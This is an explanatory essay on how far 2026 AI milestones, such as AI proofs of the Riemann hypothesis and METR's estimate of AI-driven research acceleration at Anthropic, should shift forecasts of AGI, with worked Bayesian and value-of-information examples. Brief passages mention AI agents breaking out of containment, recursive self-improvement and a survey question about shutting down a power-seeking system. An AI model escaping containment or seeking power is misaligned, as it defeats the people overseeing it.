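# How much near-term AI milestones should change forecasts of transformative AI

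## What it means to update on a milestone

People who forecast the future of AI mostly care about the probability or date of a large, distant event, such as the arrival of AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Because they can't observe that event in advance, they watch for milestones, which are smaller, earlier achievements such as a test score, a competition medal, or a proved theorem. A milestone must be specific enough that anyone can check whether AI systems reached it by a stated date. To update on a milestone is to change a forecast of the distant event because AI did or did not reach the milestone. People disagree a good deal about how large that change should be, and the mathematics of 2026 is a good case for thinking it through.

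In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for people under 20. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 the year before (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей*, 2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In October the company released several hundred further results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and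 concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions, had given a 10% probability that any further Millennium problem (the Riemann hypothesis is one) would be solved by the end of the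 year (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Suppose someone in the summer of 2026 expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, to arrive around 2040. Should they change that forecast by years, by months, or not at all?

How much the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change AGI forecasts depends on how the theorem and AGI are connected. The proof came nine years ahead of the Metaculus estimate, but that gap measures how wrong people were about one theorem, so AGI forecasts shouldn't automatically move nine years earlier too. Such connections are hard to judge even within mathematics. In the week after the proof, a real-money prediction market moved from 5% to over 50% on whether someone would settle P versus NP (whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose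 solutions they can quickly check) before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the jump an overreaction, but held that 5% had been too low and that the odds for 2029 and later were still too low.

### Events, measures and degrees of belief

What an update on a milestone means depends largely on which distant event the forecaster has in mind. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while AGI is defined by ability, and its definitions vary. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or beats people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition. At the start of 2026, the AI forecaster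 Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She conceded that "AGI" is a vague term and tries to avoid it.

The vagueness of "AGI" makes forecasts of it harder to update. Someone who counts the systems of 2025 as AGI has nothing left to forecast, and two people who agree on every fact about the Riemann proof can still report different AGI forecasts because they define the term differently. Cotra instead forecasts a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

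An AI system's proof of a theorem is only indirect evidence about self-sufficient AI. The proof would have to be a sign of AI that can do research in general, the research would have to carry over to robotics and chip-making, and companies would then have to build the machines and put them to work. The proof is much more direct evidence about AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. A forecaster can therefore consistently make a large update about automated AI research and a small one about self-sufficient AI from the same proof.

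Milestones are often defined by standard measures such as benchmarks and time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and a typical milestone is a stated score on one. The six problems of an Olympiad paper work as a very small benchmark. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. A system with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

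Probability here means a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun history to count how often AGI arrives by 2035. A forecaster who says 40% is stating how strongly they expect it, given what they know at the time, and should be willing to bet at matching odds. They should change the number when they learn something they had not already taken into account.

That last condition explains why an attentive forecaster had much less to learn from the Olympiad result than from the Riemann proof. Anyone who had followed the score of 35 in 2025 could have predicted full marks. InternetUA also relayed a report from an investor who gave the 2026 questions to four other models and found that all four got everything right, so RedNote's score looks more typical of the field than exceptional. The Riemann proof, by contrast, contradicted what nearly everyone had believed the week before.

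Evidence can also come from places a forecaster doesn't think to look. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such an event when it may already have happened.

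### What a milestone can inform

A milestone can change a forecaster's mind about whether the distant event will happen by some date, about when it will happen, or about which theory of AI progress is right. People often treat these as one question, but a milestone can matter more for one than for another.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many dates, so "my timelines got shorter" can describe different changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that current methods will either lead to AGI in the early 2030s or stall, delaying it until late in the century. News that current methods are advancing faster than expected might move the early date from 2033 to 2030 without making a stall any less likely. The probability of AGI by the end of 2040 would then stay the same. Different news might persuade the forecaster that a stall is unlikely, which would raise that probability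 a great deal but might leave the single most likely year unchanged.

The forecaster's two futures differ in their theories of progress, so evidence about those theories tends to matter most. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for large language models, set out two such theories after OpenAI's October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He concluded that the new system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data that has no generality, in a field where a computer can verify every answer.

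Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from advanced AI for decades, also starts from verification but reaches a more alarming conclusion than Marcus. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including building better AI. Under both his theory and Marcus's sceptical one, we should expect AI to keep proving theorems, because theorems are where checking is easiest. Another famous theorem would therefore do little to decide between them. Performance on work that has no automatic checker would be better evidence, as would a clear measurement of how far AI speeds up AI research. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

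### Two extreme answers

One extreme answer is that each milestone shows that the distant event is nearer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came close to this view in September, after Navier–Stokes and before the Riemann proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say an AI takeover would not come without warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened. On this argument, someone who held the sceptics' view in 2006 and simply adds the news of 2026 should be alarmed. Aaronson is impatient with people who respond to each achievement by naming a harder one as the real test.

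Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, so the achievements of 2026 suggest that AI may be able to start improving itself within months. Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign, more often than any other single challenge, whereas one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results came from famous problems that happened to be easy for it. In 2024, for example, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that if an AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems.

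Naming a test in advance is valuable because it stops people from choosing the test after they have seen the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is a good one. The sceptics of 2006 presumably picked the Millennium problems because they assumed that only a broadly capable mind could solve them, which was itself a theory of AI. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still can't do most of what people do, one reasonable conclusion is that the test was poorly chosen. A sceptic can honestly say so, but Aaronson's complaint applies to anyone who says it every time and never commits to a better test.

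At the other extreme is the view that each milestone shows only that this particular task was easier than it looked. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof “truly, genuinely amazing” and denies that it means AGI has arrived, or anything like it. Alpöge guided the work over a period of months, and Marcus argues that AGI would not have needed the guide. Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives some support to both sides. It describes a human mathematician finding the right setting in which to combine two ideas, and then a model that “far outpaced me near the finish line”. (The letter is also an Anthropic employee's account of an Anthropic model.)

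A better argument for this view comes from what people thought a proof would take. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof needed far less hardware. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new link between areas. Williams reports that it is too early to say whether the proof contains new mathematics of this kind, because it is long and still rough. If it turns out to contain little, the milestone was a weaker sign of inventiveness than its reputation suggested.

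Nate Soares, another prominent voice on AI risk, accepts the “easier than expected” argument. In the reply that Häggström quotes, he says that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, then finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be “easier than expected” too. This seems right, because a surprise about one task is some evidence about others. Anyone who thinks the surprise applies only to mathematics needs a reason why other tasks are different. Marcus's point about verification is a strong reason for tasks like planning a wedding, but a weaker one for AI research, where experiments do return a score, though far more slowly and expensively than a proof checker does.

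Neither extreme works as a general rule. A forecaster who moves AGI nearer after every success, including fully expected ones, will change the forecast even when they have learned nothing, and one who dismisses every success could not change their mind until AGI arrived. The people quoted here hold milder views. Marcus allowed in October that the new system might be a real step toward AGI, and Aaronson grants that there is enormous uncertainty about what comes next.

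The size of the update matters because people make plans years ahead based on it. Aaronson no longer knows what career advice to give graduate students, and a student starting a doctorate or a government planning a power grid faces a similar difficulty. People may abandon good plans if they overreact to a proof, or realize their mistake too late to change course if they ignore it.

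## Working out how far one milestone should move a forecast

The rule for sizing an update bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an English minister of the eighteenth century. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something will happen with the probability that it won't. A 30% probability is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they hold before the news, and multiplies:

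posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability a forecaster should hold after the news. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the distant event is coming, divided by its probability if the event isn't coming.

Suppose the distant event is AGI by the end of 2035, and the forecaster gives it a 30% chance, which is odds of about 0.43. Milestone A is AI managing a particular research task by the end of 2028. The forecaster thinks this has a 90% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 50% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 50, or 1.8. If AI reaches the milestone, multiplying 0.43 by 1.8 gives odds of 0.77, a probability of about 44%. If AI misses it, the likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2, and the forecast drops to about 8%.

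Milestone B is easier. The forecaster gives it a 98% chance if AGI is coming and 90% if it isn't, so reaching it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 and raises the forecast from 30% to about 32%. A miss has a 2% chance if AGI is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is again 0.2 and the forecast again drops to about 8%. Watching B will therefore very likely change the forecast only slightly, with a small chance of a large drop.

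### Surprise, impressiveness and balance

These calculations don't depend on how impressive the milestone is. Suppose the forecaster thinks a proof of some famous theorem by 2028 has a 2% chance if AGI is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. The proof would be front-page news, and it would raise the forecast from 30% to 46%. A dull milestone with chances of 80% and 40% would raise it by the same amount, because the ratio is also 2. If the proof had a 2% chance either way, it should not change the AGI forecast.

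Surprise does matter in one way, because it leaves room for a large update. The posterior can never exceed the prior divided by the overall probability of the news. For milestone B the overall probability is 92.4% (30% of 98% plus 70% of 90%), so no likelihoods with this total could raise the forecast above 32.5%. Someone who was 95% sure that an AI would get full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad could have raised a 30% forecast to 31.6% at most. The Riemann proof had no such ceiling, but that doesn't mean the update should be large.

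The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must also equal the prior. Milestone A has an overall probability of 62%, and 62% of 43.5% plus 38% of 7.9% comes to the prior of 30%. For milestone B, 92.4% of 31.8% plus 7.6% of 7.9% also comes to 30%. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. On the discussion site LessWrong it is known as "conservation of expected evidence", and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

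Forecasters can quickly check whether their planned updates are consistent. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance and plans to raise that to 45% if AI reaches milestone A, but stay at 30% if it doesn't, since a miss would only mean a delay. If they give the milestone a 62% chance, their expected forecast after the result is about 39%. Either their forecast should be about 39% today, or a miss should lower it below 30%.

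The method's main weakness is that the forecaster has to make up the likelihoods. The harder one to judge is usually the chance that AI reaches the milestone even if the distant event isn't coming. Raising that number for milestone A from 50% to 70% means a success takes the forecast to about 35% instead of 44%. Much of the disagreement about the Riemann proof is over this number. Marcus's point that a computer can check every answer in mathematics is a reason to set it high, because it suggests AI could prove great theorems while AGI is still far off. The arithmetic can't settle whether Marcus is right, but it shows how much the forecast depends on this number.

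### Counting the date, and counting a miss

Recording only whether a milestone was met discards most of what a forecaster could learn from it. For milestone A, the forecaster can spread the same totals of 90% and 50% over the four half-years before the deadline. If AGI is coming, the forecaster expects success early; otherwise, success could come at any time or not at all.

| When AI reaches milestone A | Chance if AGI is coming by 2035 | Chance if it isn't | Forecast afterwards |
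|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Second half of 2027 | 30% | 12% | 52% |
| First half of 2028 | 12% | 13% | 28% |
| Second half of 2028 | 8% | 15% | 19% |
| Not by the end of 2028 | 10% | 50% | 8% |

A forecaster who records only that AI succeeded would move to 44% in all four cases, while one who also records the date would move to between 63% and 19%, depending on the date. A success in late 2028 should lower the forecast, because if AGI were coming by 2035, AI would probably have reached the milestone sooner.

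Real forecasts also show that the date of a milestone can be more informative than whether it happens by a distant deadline. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a person about a day. In Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), thirteen forecasters gave a median date of March 31, 2027 for AI reaching 1.5 on RE-Bench. They put a quarter of the probability before September 2026 and another quarter after October 2027, including only 0.9% after 2029. If the question had asked only whether AI would reach the score by the end of 2029, a yes could have raised a 30% AGI forecast to 30.3% at most. Learning that AI had reached it before September 2026 could have raised the forecast much further.

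The date a milestone is reached can be evidence even when the milestone itself was expected. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be above roughly 15, so a 12-hour horizon by December would have looked nearly certain. But METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with ten months of the year left, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. The estimate was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and such noise brings a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Cotra therefore relied partly on the fact that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

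The forecaster should also lower the forecast gradually as time passes without a success, rather than all at once at the deadline, because that time is already evidence. On the figures in the table, the forecast should fall from 30% to 22% if there has been no success by the middle of 2027, to 14% by the end of that year, to 11% by the middle of 2028 and to 8% at the deadline. Most of the fall therefore comes well before the deadline. A success soon after the deadline should raise the forecast again. If the forecaster gives success in the first half of 2029 a 6% chance with AGI coming and a 15% chance without, a success in that period should bring the forecast from 8% back up to about 15%.

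A milestone may have no recorded success because nobody ran the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance, whether or not AGI is coming, that nobody will measure milestone A. The absence of a recorded success then lowers the forecast only to 17%. This is a practical worry for time horizons, since Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could keep building tasks that were long enough to measure the models of late 2026.

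It also helps to ask which theory of progress a missed milestone counts against. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. That didn't happen, but Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. This was evidence against both very fast progress and a return to the old trend. Someone who expected early AGI because they expected very fast progress should have moved their forecast later, while someone who had assumed a 210-day doubling time should have moved theirs earlier.

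### Asking forecasters in advance

Forecasters can estimate how much a milestone would matter before it happens by making a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event assuming that another does or doesn't happen. The difference between this and their ordinary forecast is the update they expect to make. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that collected conditional forecasts from 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

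The distant event in the pilot was a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR defined it in terms of effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Models of very different ability are hard to compare, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge how much economic value each model has.

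The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked what chance they would give it if AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median rose to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concluded that seeing AI systems reach this milestone would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups about acceleration.

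In Bayes' terms, the superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 and the experts' hardly at all. Under the balancing rule, a single person with the superforecasters' median forecasts could not give the month-long milestone more than a 44% chance. If they gave it 30%, their forecast would have to drop below 4% when AI missed it. Medians need not follow this rule, however, because they combine different people's forecasts. The experts' median could stay still while individual experts moved a long way in opposite directions.

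Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, mostly because many of them already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. One participant called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another saw at least a 50% chance of a score of 1.4, about the average of the best human scores, partly because developers would train to the test. A third doubted that RE-Bench captures the novelty and open-ended planning that AI research needs. An expected result can't raise a forecast much, whatever the test measures, while a test that leaves out the important skills is weak evidence even if the result is a surprise. The expectation was reasonable, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for RE-Bench in 2025 was basically right.

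A more demanding condition produced a larger change. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A large update is unsurprising, because a lab that can replace its researchers is already close to automating research, but such a milestone would give very little warning.

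The pilot also asked about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every outcome, and the experts' were above 18%. Supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions but didn't bring them together. We would expect this from Bayes' rule if the groups agreed about the evidence but started from different priors. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 18% to about 40%, but raises 0.5% only to about 1.5%. The groups also interpreted the scenario differently, as the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI and the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

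Replacing one or two of the eighteen participants could have changed these medians noticeably, especially since answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. The best use of the 20.5% and 18% figures is to identify which milestones are worth debating.

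People may also update differently once the news is real. In a separate study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts made before and after the forecasters learned the results of a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The median forecast of performance with the models' help was 27%, and the actual figure was 5%. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly. That may be correct, if an outbreak depends mostly on things the trial didn't test, or it may be stubbornness. These results alone don't show which.

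### The latest reading on acceleration

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided something like a measurement for the question in the pilot. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

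The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

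A doubling at one company over one year falls short of the acceleration in the pilot. If the two measures matched and had the same baseline, a year at double speed would cover two years of old progress. Anthropic would then need a second year at four times the old speed to fit six years of progress into two. But the baselines differ, which makes the doubling more impressive. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline includes part of that faster period, while the pilot's ended before it. However, METR measured tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and it cautioned that messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown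 calls* (2026).

Suppose someone gave the pilot's question 20%, and thinks a measured doubling by late 2026 had a 60% chance if a threefold acceleration is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the doubling should move them to 50%. But the 15% depends on there being few other ways to get a doubling, and in November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024).

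On this account, OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. If the coding agents of 2025 caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount before such agents were very useful. Perhaps Anthropic made the same change in training later. A forecaster who finds this plausible might raise the 15% to 40%. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.5, and the forecast would rise from 20% to 27% instead of 50%.

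METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast now. Its reasons for this claim are redacted. The next year should help separate the two explanations. If AI assistance is driving the acceleration, progress should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, whereas if Anthropic has had a one-time change in training, its progress should stay at roughly the new speed.

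Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's explanation and thinks a doubling means more than it seems to. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each had contributed half and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times, Cotra's range, requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra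 calls the METR report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. However, the implied speed-up of researchers shrinks quickly if AI assistance accounts for only a small part of the doubling.

A forecaster should also count the acceleration from when it happened, which was some time before METR published its estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

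How much people changed their minds in November depended on what they had expected. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), reports only minor updates, having made the major ones earlier. He says anyone who made a major update in November must have made a mistake before. But a large update alone doesn't show a mistake, because a consistent forecaster who gives something a small chance will sometimes see it happen and should then change the forecast a lot. Mowshowitz's better argument is that there was already public evidence, including Anthropic's estimate, published six weeks earlier, of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A forecaster who had overlooked that estimate was updating in November on old evidence as well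 as new.

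## Choosing milestones worth watching

Working out likelihoods takes effort, and nobody can do it for every benchmark and prize. A forecaster does better to pick a few milestones in advance, choosing those whose results will probably change the forecast. The usual way to score them is by value of information, which is how much uncertainty about the distant event the forecaster expects to lose by learning whether AI reached the milestone. (Economists often use the term for what an answer is worth, in money, to someone with a decision to make. Here it measures only uncertainty.)

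### Scoring a milestone

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a forecast with probability p, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. A 30% forecast has 0.88 bits, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has none. The value of information is today's entropy minus the probability-weighted average of the entropy after each possible result.

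The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast has moved, leads to the same number. If a forecast moves from p to r, then:

KL = r log(r / p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / (1 − p))

value of information = P(reached) × KL if reached + P(missed) × KL if missed

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, prove that the two methods agree on average.

Milestone A from the previous section could move a 30% forecast of AGI up to 44% or down to 8%. The rise has a 62% chance and gives 0.059 bits of information, while the fall has a 38% chance and gives 0.213 bits, so the expected information is 0.117 bits. For the easier milestone B, the likely rise to 32% gives only 0.001 bits. The fall again gives 0.213 bits but has only a 7.6% chance, so the expected information is 0.017 bits.

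Bits are hard to interpret, so *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) divides the score by the highest score any question could get from that forecaster. This maximum is the entropy of the current forecast, because a question that settled the outcome would remove all the uncertainty. Milestone A scores about 13% of the maximum and B about 2%. Dividing by the maximum also allows comparisons between people with very different forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance has only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty to remove, so even an excellent question would score close to zero in bits.

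Famous milestones can score low on this measure. In the previous section's example, proving a famous theorem (with a chance of 1% to 2%) and reaching a dull milestone (40% to 80%) would raise the forecast equally. But the dull milestone scores about 12% of the maximum and the theorem about 0.1%, because the theorem will almost certainly stay unproved, and the forecaster will learn almost nothing from that. The likelihood ratio of a success doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out how likely the success is.

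### Better questions from experts

Most public forecasting questions about AI exist because people find them interesting in themselves. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability a lot. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely, and the researchers offered a $1,000 prize for the best questions. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle.

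Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these snap judgements, among others, to draw up a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

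The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two are popular platform questions. A separate group of experts worried about AI rated most of the same questions, with four to six people answering each.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | not asked |
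| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AGI that passes tests of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
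| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Some of these averages depend heavily on a few strong opinions. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut people off from money and voting, but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because most of the interview questions had passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' judgements, while the team chose the platform questions mainly for their number of users. The nine-fold difference is therefore evidence for interviewing and filtering together, and filtering a long list of platform questions might reduce it.

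The ranking depends heavily on the study's use of human extinction, rather than a capability such as AGI, as the distant event. The superforecasters gave AI a 43% chance of passing the Turing test in time, so the result was very uncertain, but the milestone scored badly because a pass would have raised their extinction forecasts by a factor of only about 1.1. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive might learn a good deal from the same pass. Human–machine parity is an even clearer example. It is close to being AGI itself, yet the superforecasters on average would not have changed their extinction forecasts at all if it came before 2040.

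We therefore shouldn't use the table to choose milestones for AGI, but we can use the same method, which is to ask informed people what would change their minds and then score their answers. A question's popularity seems likely to be a poor guide to its value for other distant events too. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone try the method on four of the study's best questions, by forecasting the chance of extinction if each indicator happens and if it doesn't.

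The experts also found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%. That makes sense for an event as late as 2100, but the score is less useful on its own because the most informative milestones may come too late to help anyone plan.

All these scores depend on people predicting their own reactions, but Dai and colleagues measured real ones. They had eight language models write a smaller question for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each smaller question should be settled within a 30-day window. They compared the market price of the original question in the day before the smaller question's answer came out with the price in the day after. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, and the weaker models did no better than the baseline.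 Some of the questions may have been better than these results suggest, since traders often see an answer coming and move the price early. Even so, it seems hard to tell in advance which news will matter.

A forecaster can't check a single milestone's score afterwards, because only one of its two possible results happens. Dai and colleagues could measure value of information only as an average over many questions.

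### What two opposed camps wanted to know

People often hope that a milestone will settle an argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find such milestones. The participants were eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. At the start, the median forecast was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI.

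The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. Progress in AI capabilities was a weak crux. Both camps thought it more likely than not that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, but the question's median score was 0.48% of the maximum for the worried camp and zero for the sceptics. A question about AI assembling a complicated model car scored about as low, and one on whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 scored zero in both camps.

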